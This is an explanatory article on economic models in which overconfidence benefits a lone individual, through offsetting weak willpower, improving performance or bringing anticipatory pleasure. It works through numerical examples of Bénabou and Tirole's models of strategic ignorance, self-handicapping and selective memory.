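# How overconfidence can pay without a rival: willpower, performance and anticipation in economic models

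## When accurate beliefs are best

Overconfidence is the belief that one's ability or chance of success is higher than it really is. Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, list car accidents, failed internet firms, day trading, the loss of a space shuttle and lost wars as harms of overconfidence. The bias is still common, and theorists have looked for a benefit that might outweigh these harms. In the contest model of Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, two individuals decide whether to claim a resource without knowing exactly how strong the other is. Those who overrate themselves can gain because stronger but cautious rivals sometimes make no claim. The models below have no rival, no contested resource and no losses from conflict.

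In three economic models, overconfidence can benefit a person acting alone. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, confidence offsets weak willpower. In Compte and Postlewaite's *Confidence-Enhanced Performance* (2004), it raises the chance of success. In Brunnermeier and Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005), people enjoy good prospects in advance, so an optimistic forecast is pleasant in itself. Each model adds one of these benefits to the ordinary case, in which the true belief is best and every error leaves the person worse off.

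### Three meanings of the word

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three things that psychologists have called "overconfidence". Overestimation means overrating one's own performance or chance of success, as when a student thinks she got five quiz questions right but got only three. Overplacement means overrating one's rank, as when she thinks she came first in a class where half the students beat her. Overprecision means being too certain. If people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, the range should contain it nine times in ten, but in such experiments it does so less than half the time. By Moore and Healy's count, about 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence concern overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement.

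The three kinds of overconfidence often don't occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but wrongly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, both errors reverse. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even less about other people's. Suppose students expect to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is so hard that nearly everyone gets 2. A student has only a rough sense of how she did, so she might guess 3 for herself. She knows even less about how her classmates did, so her guess for them stays closer to 5, say at 4. She has overestimated her score and underplaced herself, and neither vanity nor modesty is needed to explain these errors.

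The most common experimental method makes the evidence even harder to interpret. Researchers ask a question with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then ask how likely the person is to have answered correctly. Someone who is too sure of her answer overestimates both her performance and the precision of her knowledge, and researchers cannot separate the two errors from the data. About 74% of the overestimation studies that Moore and Healy counted use this method.

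The three economic models concern overestimation, which is believing that one's chance of success is higher than it is. From here on, "overconfidence" without qualification means overestimation. Overplacement appears in Bénabou and Tirole's work only as a by-product, since a population that forgets bad news about itself will contain many people who think themselves better than average. Brunnermeier and Parker call consumers "overconfident" when they underestimate the uncertainty of their future income and "optimistic" when they overestimate its average, so optimism in their sense corresponds to overconfidence here.

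These distinctions affect how well the psychological evidence supports the models. Compte and Postlewaite motivate their model partly with a survey in which nearly nine in ten federal magistrate judges placed themselves in the half of their group least often overturned by higher courts, which is evidence about rank. They also cite the finding that people who are 90% certain of an answer are typically right about 60% of the time, which comes from the method that mixes overestimation with overprecision. Neither finding is a clean measurement of someone overrating her own chance of success at a task she performs repeatedly.

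Researchers disagree about whether the three forms of overconfidence have a common source within the person. If they do, evidence for one form would count towards another. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, compared the three forms across domains, occasions and measures and found only mixed support for a stable trait. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, report substantial evidence for a "core overconfidence" that is stable over short and long periods. Even if the forms share a trait, they would not be interchangeable in a model, because each affects choices differently.

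### The example task

Suppose a person repeatedly faces the same kind of task. Success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. Trying has a cost, c, which varies from one occasion to the next, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person sees the cost before deciding whether to try. The true chance of success is ρ, which is 0.5 unless stated otherwise, and the person believes it is p. Compte and Postlewaite's example is a lawyer who accepts or declines cases. Winning is worth 1, and the cost of taking a case is the safe work, such as drawing up a will, that the lawyer gives up to argue it.

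A person who cares only about average earnings should try whenever the believed chance of success is at least as large as the cost, that is, whenever p ≥ c. What does this rule earn? An attempt at cost c brings in ρ − c on average, using the true chance, because the world pays out according to ρ whatever the person thinks. The person attempts every task that costs up to p. Adding up over those costs gives

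∫₀ᵖ (ρ − c) dc = ρp − p²/2.

The person tries on a share p of all occasions and succeeds in a share ρ of those attempts, which yields ρp. The costs of the attempts are spread evenly from 0 to p, so they average p/2, which comes to p × p/2 = p²/2 over all occasions.

The slope of this expression with respect to p is ρ − p, so earnings rise with the belief until it reaches the truth, p = ρ, and fall beyond that point. With ρ = 0.5, an accurate person earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25/2 = 0.125 per occasion, while someone who believes 0.6 earns 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.36/2 = 0.12. The last column of the table gives the average that the person expects to earn before seeing the cost. This is p²/2, because she uses her belief p in place of the true ρ.

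| Belief p (true chance 0.5) | Average earnings | Loss against accuracy | What the person expects to earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| 0.4 | 0.120 | 0.005 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.120 | 0.005 | 0.180 |
| 0.7 | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.245 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.500 |

A person certain of success tries everything and gains nothing on average, the same as someone who never tries. An underconfident person loses as much by passing up good tasks as an equally overconfident person loses by taking on bad ones.

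Compte and Postlewaite prove that the peak is at p = ρ for any smooth spread of costs over the range, not just an even one. As long as the chance of success stays fixed, a bias can only change which tasks the person attempts. An overconfident person makes the right decision about every task that costs less than ρ or more than p, and the wrong one about every task in between, so the bias brings no gain to offset these mistakes. The result also holds when the person chooses how much effort to put in, rather than whether to attempt a task. Bénabou and Tirole point out that evenly spread costs are mathematically equivalent to a choice of effort e that costs e²/2. A person who maximises pe − e²/2 chooses e = p and earns ρp − p²/2, the same formula as before.

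A person can also earn more by learning her true chance of success. Suppose it is either 0.3 or 0.7, each equally likely, and she doesn't know which. If she relies on her best single estimate, 0.5, she earns 0.125 on average. If she learns the truth, she earns 0.3²/2 = 0.045 in the bad case and 0.7²/2 = 0.245 in the good one, which averages 0.145. Bad news helps her here because it stops her attempting tasks that would lose money. Bénabou and Tirole show more generally that, for a person without willpower problems, learning her own ability can never lower her expected earnings.

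The same example shows why overprecision has no direct effect. A person who is certain that her chance is 0.5 and a person who thinks 0.3 and 0.7 are equally likely make the same choices and earn the same amount, because the rule p ≥ c depends only on the average of their beliefs. This holds for risk-neutral people, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model. Excessive certainty could still hurt someone indirectly, by leading her to think she has nothing left to learn.

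### Why a small error costs little

Subtracting the earnings at belief p from the best possible earnings, ρ²/2, gives the loss from a wrong belief:

ρ²/2 − (ρp − p²/2) = (p − ρ)²/2.

The loss grows with the square of the error. A belief of 0.6, which is an error of 0.1, leads to mistaken attempts at tasks with costs between 0.5 and 0.6. One occasion in ten falls in that band. Since the prize is worth 0.5, the loss on these tasks ranges from 0 to 0.1 and averages 0.05. The expected loss is therefore 0.005, or 4% of what an accurate person earns. Doubling the error doubles both the number of mistakes and the average loss on each, so the expected loss quadruples to 0.02.

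Economists call a loss of this kind second-order, and a gain proportional to the error first-order. Suppose overconfidence also brought a benefit equal to 0.05 times the error. An error of 0.01 would then bring a gain of 0.0005, ten times the loss of 0.00005. The net gain would be largest at an error of 0.05, fall to zero at 0.1 and become a loss beyond that. Even if the benefit were a hundred times weaker, some very small error would still bring a net gain. So any first-order benefit of overconfidence, however slight, makes some overconfidence better than none.

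All three models rely on this asymmetry. Compte and Postlewaite's main proposition depends on it: a slight rise in confidence above the accurate level distorts decisions at only a few costs, and does little harm at each, but improves performance on every task the person attempts. Brunnermeier and Parker use the same argument for an investor choosing how much of a risky asset to hold, where a slight departure from the best holding leaves expected utility almost unchanged. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the first-order benefit comes from worthwhile tasks that the person would otherwise have shirked.

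The argument shows only that the best amount of overconfidence is above zero, not that it is large enough to notice. It also holds only for someone who starts out accurate. A person who already believes 0.7 and moves to 0.8 loses a further 0.025, five times the loss from the first step from 0.5 to 0.6, and Compte and Postlewaite warn that larger increases in confidence can be very costly. The argument also depends on task costs being spread out. If every task cost exactly 0.55, a belief of 0.54 would do no harm, while a belief of 0.55 would lead the person to attempt all of them and lose 0.05 each time. Finally, underconfidence causes the same loss as an equal amount of overconfidence, so a little underconfidence is best where modesty brings the first-order benefit. Bénabou and Tirole discuss such a case, in which people who think highly of their ability are tempted to coast.

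### The assumptions behind the benchmark

The result that accurate beliefs are best depends on three assumptions that are easy to miss because they seem natural. First, the person applies the right rule when the moment comes, trying exactly when p ≥ c. Second, the true chance ρ does not depend on what the person believes. Third, beliefs matter only through the choices they lead to, so holding one is neither pleasant nor painful. Each of the three models drops one of these assumptions.

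Compte and Postlewaite let the chance of success vary. Their lawyer argues less well when he is anxious, and past failures make him anxious, so how he remembers his record affects his chance of success in the next case. Raising p can therefore raise ρ, so the table above, which holds ρ at 0.5 in every row, does not apply to him.

Brunnermeier and Parker drop the assumption that beliefs are neither pleasant nor painful. They start from anticipatory utility, the pleasure or dread people feel now about what they expect later, an idea that goes back to Bentham and Hume. Someone looking forward to a holiday already enjoys it a little, and someone awaiting a diagnosis may suffer before any illness. In the example task, the person who believes 0.6 looks forward to earning 0.18 and receives 0.12, whereas the accurate person expects 0.125 and gets it. The first person is worse off if only earnings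 count, but may be better off if anticipation counts too. Brunnermeier and Parker call the usual case for accurate beliefs "somewhat inconsistent", since it assumes that people care enough about the future to plan for it but feel nothing now about what they expect. That charge seems too strong, because a person can act on a forecast without savouring it. Whether people do savour their forecasts, and how much, is a psychological question that an argument about consistency cannot settle.

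Bénabou and Tirole drop the assumption that the person applies the right rule. They build on present bias, the extra weight that people give to the present over all later dates. In the standard formula, a person multiplies every future payoff by β, a number below 1, on top of any ordinary discounting for delay. Suppose β is 0.8 and the person has an accurate belief of 0.5. The evening before, both the cost of the work and its reward lie in the future, so β reduces both in the same proportion and the person intends to try whenever the cost is at most 0.5. The next morning the cost is immediate, so β reduces only the reward, to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the person skips any task that costs more than that. One task in ten costs between 0.4 and 0.5, and the person plans to try these tasks but then skips them. Economists call this kind of reversal time inconsistency.

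The strength of present bias depends on what is at stake. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies and estimated β at about 0.94 for money, after correcting for selective reporting, and 0.75 for other rewards. The bias for real effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards such as consumption. In the example task, ignoring ordinary discounting, the person would lose less than 0.001 per occasion with a β of 0.94 and about 0.008 with a β of 0.75. With a β of 0.8 the loss is 0.005, exactly what the person with no present bias lost by believing 0.6. Here, though, the belief is accurate and the mistake is to attempt too little.

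## Self-confidence against weak willpower

Present bias makes a person skip some worthwhile tasks she had planned to try. If she can't bind herself to the plan, a higher opinion of her chances could still get her to try them, because a larger expected reward offsets the discount she applies to it. This is the benefit of confidence in Bénabou and Tirole's model. They mention that people also want a good opinion of themselves because it is pleasant and helps them convince others, but they concentrate on motivation because motivation also explains why people sometimes prefer to think badly of their prospects.

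### One person with two thresholds

The model has three dates. At date 0 the person does something that affects what she will later know about herself, such as taking a test or asking a colleague for an opinion. At date 1 she decides whether to work on a task, which costs her c. At date 2 she receives a prize, V, if she has succeeded, and nothing if she has failed. Bénabou and Tirole call her Self 0 at date 0 and Self 1 at date 1. Besides β, the model includes an ordinary discount factor, δ, which is no larger than 1 and multiplies a payoff once for every date she has to wait. If δ is 0.9, a prize of 1 at the next date is worth 0.9 today, before applying β.

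Self 1 pays the cost at once and waits one date for the prize, so she works if βδpV is greater than c, where p is her believed chance of success. Rearranged, the condition is

p > c/(βδV).

For Self 0, both lie in the future, so β drops out and she wants Self 1 to work whenever

p > c/(δV).

Suppose that δ and V are both 1, β is 0.8 and the task costs 0.4. Self 0 wants the work done if the chance of success is above 0.4, but Self 1 does it only if the chance is above 0.5. Someone whose chance is 0.45 therefore intends to work and then doesn't. The same problem arises if she is unsure about the size of the prize or the difficulty of the task instead of her ability, since any good news about the return to effort makes Self 1 more willing to work.

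What would Self 0 like Self 1 to believe? Let the cost vary evenly between 0 and 1 again, as in the example task. Self 1 tries every task that costs up to βp, so her average earnings are

∫₀ᵝᵖ (ρ − c) dc = ρβp − (βp)²/2.

Earnings peak where βp = ρ, so the best belief from Self 0's point of view is the truth divided by β. With ρ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, that is 0.625. An accurate Self 1 earns 0.12, while a Self 1 who believes 0.625 tries every task up to 0.5 and earns 0.125, as much as an accurate person with perfect willpower. Any belief between 0.5 and 0.75 earns her more than an accurate one. At 0.75 the bad tasks she takes on cancel the gain, and if she is certain of success she earns only 0.08. The gain from a small error is first-order. Raising her belief from 0.5 to 0.51 adds nearly 0.0008, whereas the same error lowers the earnings of a person without present bias by only 0.00005. With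 the estimates of β that Cheung and colleagues obtained, the ideal belief would be about 0.53 for money (β = 0.94) and 0.67 for other rewards (β = 0.75).

Overconfidence is a second-best remedy in this model, since it helps only because the person can't remove another distortion. If she could commit herself in advance, an accurate belief would serve her best. Whether overconfidence brings a gain also depends on which self's judgement counts. Self 0 sees an attempt at a task costing 0.45 as a gain of 0.05. For Self 1, who bears the cost now, the attempt is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.45, a loss of 0.05, and she makes it only because she overestimates her chances. Bénabou and Tirole measure welfare from date 0. That makes sense if present bias is a weakness the person would like to be rid of, but anyone who takes Self 1's impatience as a genuine preference would say that Self 0 has tricked her into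 working.

Self 0 can't simply choose the belief of 0.625 for Self 1, because the person in Bénabou and Tirole's model draws sensible conclusions from what she knows, including that she has a motive to flatter herself. Self 0 might try to distort what Self 1 remembers. More simply, she can decide how much Self 1 will find out.

### When it pays not to know

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, showed that a person with present bias may turn down free information. In their model, she decides whether to consume a good that may harm her later, and she can learn how harmful it is. If she can't commit to her future choices, she may stop learning while still uncertain, which leaves all her successive selves better off than if she had learned everything.

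Bénabou and Tirole apply the idea to ability. Suppose Self 0 can either learn her chance of success exactly or learn nothing, and that Self 1 would work if she learned nothing. If the chance turns out to be below c/(δV), the news saves her from a task that isn't worth doing. If it turns out to lie between the two thresholds, Self 1 drops a task that Self 0 considers worthwhile. News that the chance is above c/(βδV) changes nothing, because she would have worked anyway. The value of information is therefore

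G − L,

where G, the gain from avoiding overconfidence, adds up c − δρV over every chance ρ below c/(δV), and L, the loss of motivation, adds up δρV − c over every ρ between the thresholds. Each term counts in proportion to its probability.

In this example, β = 0.8, the cost is 0.4, and δ and V are again 1. The person thinks her chance of success is 0.2, 0.45 or 0.75, with the probabilities in the table.

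| True chance ρ | Probability | Worth of trying (ρ − c) | What Self 1 does if she knows ρ | Effect of learning ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.20 | Doesn't try | +0.020 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | +0.05 | Doesn't try | −0.025 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | +0.35 | Tries | 0 |

Her average chance is 0.545, which is above 0.5, so without news Self 1 tries and earns 0.145 on average. If she learns the truth, she earns 0.14 on average, so Self 0 prefers not to know. If β were 1, Self 1 would also try at a chance of 0.45, and learning would bring the gain of 0.02 with no loss to offset it.

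Ignorance helps in this example only if her willpower is moderately weak. If β is above about 0.89, she tries even when she learns that her chance is 0.45, so learning the truth does no harm. If β is 0.7, she doesn't try even without news, so ignorance doesn't motivate her. Learning the truth is then worth 0.14, because she may discover that her chance is 0.75 and try.

The example also depends on every task costing 0.4. If costs are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, a person with a β of 0.8 who knows her true chance ρ earns 0.48ρ². If that chance is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, she earns 0.139 on average when she learns which it is and 0.12 when she doesn't. Ignorance never helps when costs are evenly spread, although an inflated belief does, because ignorance can't raise a sensible person's beliefs on average. It makes her too hopeful when her chance is 0.3 and too pessimistic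 when it is 0.7, and the pessimism does more harm.

Ignorance can be better when demanding tasks are rare, because a slightly pessimistic person then misses few opportunities. Bénabou and Tirole show that for ignorance to be better whatever the possible abilities are, the frequency of tasks must fall faster than e^((2 − β)/(1 − β)) rises, where e is the effort a task requires. With a β of 0.8 the exponent is 6, so tasks that take twice the effort must be more than 64 times rarer. With a β of 0.94 it is nearly 18. Conditions this strict suggest that the wish to remain ignorant should be confined to particular kinds of task.

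In a review of the early work, Brocas and Carrillo (2000) concluded that strategic ignorance systematically biases the payoffs people perceive. One explanation is that people stop looking for information when their current belief keeps them disciplined and continue looking when it doesn't, so helpful errors last longer.

People also avoid information so that they can give in to temptation. In an experiment in *Strategic self-ignorance* (2016), 58% of subjects chose to ignore free information about the calories in a restaurant-style meal. The paper's explanation is that not knowing the calorie count gives people an excuse to over-indulge with less guilt. Avoiding information is therefore weak evidence that people use ignorance to strengthen their willpower, and we also need to know whether they then keep to their plans.

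### Who avoids feedback and who seeks it

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people who are confident enough to work have more to fear from the truth than insecure people do. The next table compares four people with a β of 0.8 who face the same task, with a cost of 0.4, but start with different beliefs.

| Initial confidence | Probabilities of ρ = 0.2, 0.45, 0.75 | Average chance | Tries without news? | Value of learning the truth |
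|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.435 | No | +0.07 |
| Moderate | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.545 | Yes | −0.005 |
| High | 0.05, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.588 | Yes | −0.0125 |
| Very high | 0.004, 0.036, 0.96 | 0.737 | Yes | −0.001 |

Bénabou and Tirole prove that if one person prefers not to learn her ability, so does anyone with higher initial confidence. Discouraging news is more likely to sap a more confident person's motivation than to save her from a hopeless task. Higher confidence here means that the higher a chance of success, the more weight she gives it relative to the other person. A higher average isn't enough. Someone who gives the three chances probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 has an average of 0.58, above that of the moderately confident person, but she wants to learn her ability because she gains 0.04 from learning and loses only 0.01.

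The proof concerns only whether information helps or hurts. As confidence grows, the size of the harm rises and then falls, because a very confident person has much to lose but is unlikely to hear bad news. This matters for self-handicapping, which means putting obstacles in the way of one's own success. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments in which people with fragile confidence chose to take a drug that impairs performance before an intelligence test, and everyday cases such as drinking or preparing badly before an important task. A failure after a night of drinking reveals little about ability, so the person can keep her opinion of herself.

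In the model, the person chooses between an efficient action that reveals her ability and a wasteful one that hides it. She handicaps herself if she loses less from the waste than the value she places on ignorance, which Self 0 multiplies by β because it lies in the future. The moderately confident person in the table would give up at most 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004 to avoid learning the truth, the highly confident one 0.01 and the very confident one 0.0008. Since the task is worth 0.145 or more to each of them, this motive can explain small handicaps but not why someone would deliberately wreck a career. The model doesn't determine whether confident people handicap themselves more than others. Psychologists hadn't settled the question either when Bénabou and Tirole wrote, though somewhat more evidence suggested that people with high self-esteem were more defensive. People also seem to handicap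 themselves more in front of an audience, which suggests that some of the behaviour is meant to impress others, a motive the model leaves out.

People with low confidence have the opposite attitude to feedback. Self 1 won't work without encouragement, so bad news can't make matters worse and good news may get her started. Bénabou and Tirole predict that these people will seek out opinions and choose hard, risky tasks because success at them would be informative. They compare this to gambling for resurrection, as a firm near bankruptcy might bet everything on a long shot.

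They add that information is worth more to someone in this position the weaker her willpower, but this doesn't always follow from their formula. For the low-confidence person in the table, the truth is worth 0.095 if β is 0.9 and 0.07 if it is 0.8. Weak willpower is why she needs encouragement, but if β is 0.5 the truth is worth nothing to her, because she wouldn't try even if she knew that her chance was 0.75.

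### When pessimism motivates

So far, ability and effort have been complements, so confidence encourages work because effort brings a larger return to an able person. They can also be substitutes, when an able person needs less effort to succeed. Suppose a student is certain to pass an exam if she studies and passes with probability ρ if she doesn't. Passing is worth 1 and studying costs 0.4. The benefit of studying is 1 − ρ, which falls as ability rises. Self 0 wants her to study if ρ is below 0.6, but Self 1, with a β of 0.8, studies only if she thinks ρ is below 0.5. A student who knows her ρ is 0.55 plans to study but then doesn't. If she underestimated it as 0.45, she would study and get a payoff of 0.6 after the cost, compared with an average of 0.55 without studying.

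If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true chance is 0.5, the ideal belief is 0.375, as far below the true chance as 0.625 was above it. Psychologists call this kind of behaviour defensive pessimism. Bénabou and Tirole's examples are a student who puts her good grades down to luck before the next exam and a dieter who has lost some weight but decides he looks fatter than ever.

Pass-fail rewards often make people work less as they become more confident. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, performance is ability times effort times a random shock, and the person wins a prize if performance exceeds a fixed cutoff. Someone who expects to clear the cutoff comfortably gains little from working harder, so effort falls as perceived ability rises, provided that large shocks don't become rare too quickly. Exams, tenure decisions and sales all have this form, so the model predicts that the same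 person might try to raise her confidence before a piece-rate job and lower it before a pass-fail test.

Pessimism can also help when the pleasure comes first and the harm later, as with smoking. Suppose that smoking gives pleasure worth 0.4 now and may cause harm worth 1 later. If the risk is 0.45, Self 0 wants to abstain, but Self 1 counts the harm as 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 and smokes. If she overestimated the risk enough, she would abstain as planned. The numbers match those in the table on ignorance, with abstaining in place of work, so a smoker's pessimism about her health has the same effect as a worker's optimism about the return to effort. Carrillo and Mariotti applied their model to smoking and cited studies suggesting that most people overestimate its health risks, though public warnings could produce the same error.

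Bénabou and Tirole propose a way to test their theory. If people value confidence because it motivates them, they should protect it when ability and effort are complements and play it down when they are substitutes. Someone who simply enjoys a good opinion of herself should protect it in both cases. The test is imperfect, because a person who cares only about her feelings might also lower her expectations to make success a pleasant surprise and failure less bitter. But she would have no reason to switch between optimism and pessimism depending on whether ability and effort are complements or substitutes.

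### Confidence in one's own willpower

People can be unsure of their willpower as well as their ability. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, ask why people keep resolutions that nobody enforces, such as diets or savings targets. They assume that people don't know how strong their will is until they face temptation, and that afterwards people remember their actions better than the strength of the craving. A lapse therefore becomes evidence about how strong their will is.

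Suppose a person faces the same temptation on two weekends. In the morning she can give in at once, which is worth 0.35, or try to resist. If she tries, a craving comes in the afternoon. Holding out brings discomfort of 0.3 and a later benefit of 1, for a total of 0.7. Giving up halfway leaves her with 0.4, so even a failed attempt is better than none. But in the morning she multiplies everything except the immediate pleasure by 0.7, so she tries only if she believes there is at least a one-in-three chance that her will is strong.

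In the afternoon, her β is 0.7 if her will is strong and 0.48 if it is weak. Holding out raises the later payoff from 0.4 to 1, a gain of 0.6. A strong-willed person values this gain at 0.42, more than the discomfort of 0.3, and holds out. A weak-willed person values it at 0.288 and gives in if only this weekend matters. But if she gives in on the first weekend and remembers it, she will conclude that her will is weak and won't try on the second, which lowers her payoff by a further 0.05. That raises the gain from holding out to 0.65, which she values at 0.312, so she holds out to keep her false belief that her will is strong.

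The wish to protect her self-confidence can keep a weak-willed person from giving in to temptation if she starts out believing there is at least a one-in-three chance that her will is strong. With less confidence to protect, she gives in more often. Forced good behaviour can do harm in this model. A child whose parents make her behave learns nothing about her own will, and if she has little confidence, she may not try to control herself once they stop. Self-imposed rules can also become too strict. Someone afraid of looking weak to herself may treat every small indulgence as a test, which Bénabou and Tirole connect with workaholism, miserliness and anorexia.

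No direct test of this explanation was found. The closest was an experiment by Kirby and Guastello (2001) on people who preferred a small payment now to a larger one six days later, but made the patient choice when both payments were further off. When told that they would face the same choice five times, ten days apart, 33% switched to the larger, later payment, although each choice was free and separate. A hint that the first choice would predict the others raised this to 46%, but the difference was not statistically reliable in that sample. The result suggests that people treat today's choice as a precedent, but it doesn't show that they do so to protect their confidence.

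### Managing someone else's confidence

A parent or friend who takes the long view of someone's interests is in the same position as Self 0. A child with a β of 0.8 puts too little weight on success when she has to do her homework. In Bénabou and Tirole's (2003) *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, a well-meaning parent values that success 1/β times as much as she does, or a quarter more, and so has a reason to encourage her.

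An employer has a reason to build up a worker's confidence even if the worker has no willpower problem, because the employer shares in the successes without making the effort. In the example task, a worker with perfect willpower and a true chance of success of 0.5 tries half the tasks and succeeds at a quarter of them. If his employer convinces him that he can't fail, he tries everything and succeeds at half the tasks, but his average gain after subtracting his effort is zero. Overconfidence here benefits the employer and hurts the worker, whereas with weak willpower it benefited the overconfident person.

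Encouragement is hard to give because the recipient can ask what prompted it. Bénabou and Tirole borrow the sociologist Cooley's phrase "looking-glass self" for the way people learn about themselves from how others treat them. Suppose a teacher knows whether a pupil's chance of success at a task is 0.75 or 0.3, and the pupil has only a rough idea. Success is worth 1 to him, and the effort is worthwhile only if he expects to gain at least 0.4. If he knew his chance was 0.3, he would need a bonus of a third for succeeding, since 0.3 × 1⅓ = 0.4. At 0.75 he would need none. In equilibrium the teacher never offers the bonus to the able pupil but sometimes offers it to the less able one, because the teacher fears that this pupil already doubts himself. A pupil who is offered the bonus can infer that his chance is 0.3. He does the work this time but won't do it again once the bonus stops, because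 0.3 is less than 0.4.

This fits a classic experiment by Deci, in which students paid to solve puzzles later spent less of their free time on them than unpaid students did. There are other possible explanations, for example that rewards distract people from the activity itself. In Bénabou and Tirole's account, rewards discourage people only if the person offering them knows something the recipient doesn't, and is more inclined to offer them when the task is unpleasant or the recipient less able. Such a difference in knowledge is more likely with a child at school than with an experienced worker in a standard job. A manager who receives performance pay along with a promotion will take it as a sign of trust, and an unexpected bonus after the work is done can raise confidence, because the recipient learns that he did well.

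Other ways of dealing with people carry similar messages. Delegating a task shows faith in the person who will do it, while help may lower his self-esteem and leave him dependent. A long pep talk can be convincing because the speaker wouldn't spend so much time on someone she thought hopeless. People sometimes want to lower a partner's or colleague's confidence instead. In the 2003 paper, belittling a partner may give a person more say over their joint decisions, but the partner may then stop looking for good projects or working hard on them. People also try to influence what others think of them. In *Self-Confidence & Social Interactions*, an earlier version of this work, Tirole and Bénabou (2000) suggest that depressed people may run themselves down so that others will expect less of them or offer to help.

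## Selective memory and self-deception

Avoiding feedback works only before the feedback arrives. People often get bad news they didn't ask for, such as a failed exam or a harsh review, and someone who wants to stay confident must then forget it or explain it away. Self 0 has a reason to do this, because a discouraged Self 1 will skip tasks that are worth doing. But Self 1 is the same person and knows that Self 0 had this reason, so it is unclear how she could be fooled.

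Sartre argued that a self-deceiver would have to know and not know the same thing. Bénabou and Tirole propose that the knowing and the not knowing happen at different times. The earlier self, Self 0, knows the news and can raise or lower the chance that the later self, Self 1, will remember it. Self 1 doesn't know what she has forgotten, but she knows that she tends to forget bad news and allows for it. Psychologists call this awareness of one's own thinking metacognition. Darwin, for example, immediately wrote down any fact that went against his theories, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

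People can make bad news fade by lingering over praise, avoiding anyone who would remind them of a failure, or looking for reasons why a critic has poor taste. The model requires only that good and bad news differ in how easily they come to mind, not that people can erase memories at will. However, Self 1 must be unable to work out the news from what she did to forget it. If she gets drunk after an exam and later recalls that she drank only to forget the result, she can guess the result. Bénabou and Tirole assume that she remembers the drinking but not how much she wanted a drink for its own sake.

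### The rules of the game

At date 0 the person either receives bad news about her ability or receives no news, and no news is good news. Let q be the probability that no bad news arrives. If bad news does arrive, Self 0 chooses λ, the probability that Self 1 will remember it. Memories can disappear, but nobody can invent them, so Self 1 always believes a bad memory. If she has none, either nothing bad happened or she has forgotten it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that nothing bad happened is

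r = q/(q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)).

The top of the fraction is the probability that no bad news came, and the bottom is that probability plus the probability that bad news came and she forgot it. Bénabou and Tirole call r the reliability of her memory.

Suppose her true chance of success is 0.3 after bad news and 0.7 otherwise, and q is 0.4. Out of 100 occasions, she gets no bad news on 40 and bad news on 60. If she remembers bad news half the time, she recalls none on 40 + 30 = 70 occasions, and on 40 of these there was none to recall. So r is 40/70, or about 0.57, and when she recalls no bad news she puts her chance of success at 0.57 × 0.7 + 0.43 × 0.3, or about 0.53. If she always remembers bad news, r is 1 and she puts it at 0.7. If she always forgets, r is 0.4 and she puts it at 0.46, her average chance before any news.

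In equilibrium, Self 0 chooses the best λ given how much Self 1 trusts her memory, and Self 1 trusts it exactly as much as λ justifies.

### Why honesty and denial both last

Suppose β is 0.7, costs are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, there is no delay discounting (δ = 1), and forgetting costs nothing. After bad news, Self 0 wants Self 1 to try every task that costs up to 0.3, but Self 1 will try those that cost up to 0.7 times her belief. The table shows Self 0's average payoff after bad news, leaving out the factor β that she applies to all future payoffs.

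| What Self 1 thinks at date 1 | Belief p | Tries tasks costing up to | Payoff after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| She remembers the bad news | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.041 |
| She remembers none, but knows she always forgets it | 0.46 | 0.322 | 0.045 |
| She remembers none, and trusts her memory completely | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.027 |

If Self 1 trusts her memory completely, forgetting the bad news would make her far too confident, and she would take on many tasks that aren't worth the effort. Self 0 therefore prefers to let her remember, and Self 1 is right to trust her memory. If Self 1 instead knows that she always forgets bad news, having no bad memories doesn't reassure her. Forgetting then raises her belief only to 0.46, close to the 0.43 that Self 0 would choose for her, so Self 0 prefers to forget and Self 1 is right to be suspicious. Honesty and denial are therefore both self-sustaining. Self-awareness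 makes self-deception safer here, because it limits how overconfident the person can become.

In a third equilibrium, she sometimes forgets. Self 0 is indifferent between remembering and forgetting if a Self 1 with no bad memories tries tasks up to 0.39, which is as far above 0.3 as 0.21 is below it. This requires Self 1 to hold a belief of 0.557, so r must be about 0.64 and λ about 0.63. The equilibrium is unstable, because Self 0 would stop forgetting altogether if Self 1 trusted her memory slightly more, and would forget everything if Self 1 trusted it slightly less.

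For other values of β, forgetting is worthwhile if β is less than 0.6/(0.3 + p), where p is Self 1's belief when she has no bad memories and lies between 0.46 and 0.7. If β is above about 0.79, forgetting is never worthwhile, so honesty is the only equilibrium. If β is below 0.6, forgetting is worthwhile even when Self 1 trusts her memory completely, so denial is the only equilibrium. Between these values, all three equilibria are possible. The person in this example would be honest with the β that Cheung and colleagues estimated for money, but might be honest or in denial with their estimate for other rewards.

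Bénabou and Tirole prove that the same pattern holds for other distributions of costs, provided that forgetting is costless. As willpower weakens, the chance of remembering bad news must drop suddenly at some point, so two people with almost the same willpower can have opposite habits of mind, and even two identical people can. Bénabou (2015), in *The Economics of Motivated Beliefs*, calls these habits "cognitive styles" that go with different degrees of trust in oneself.

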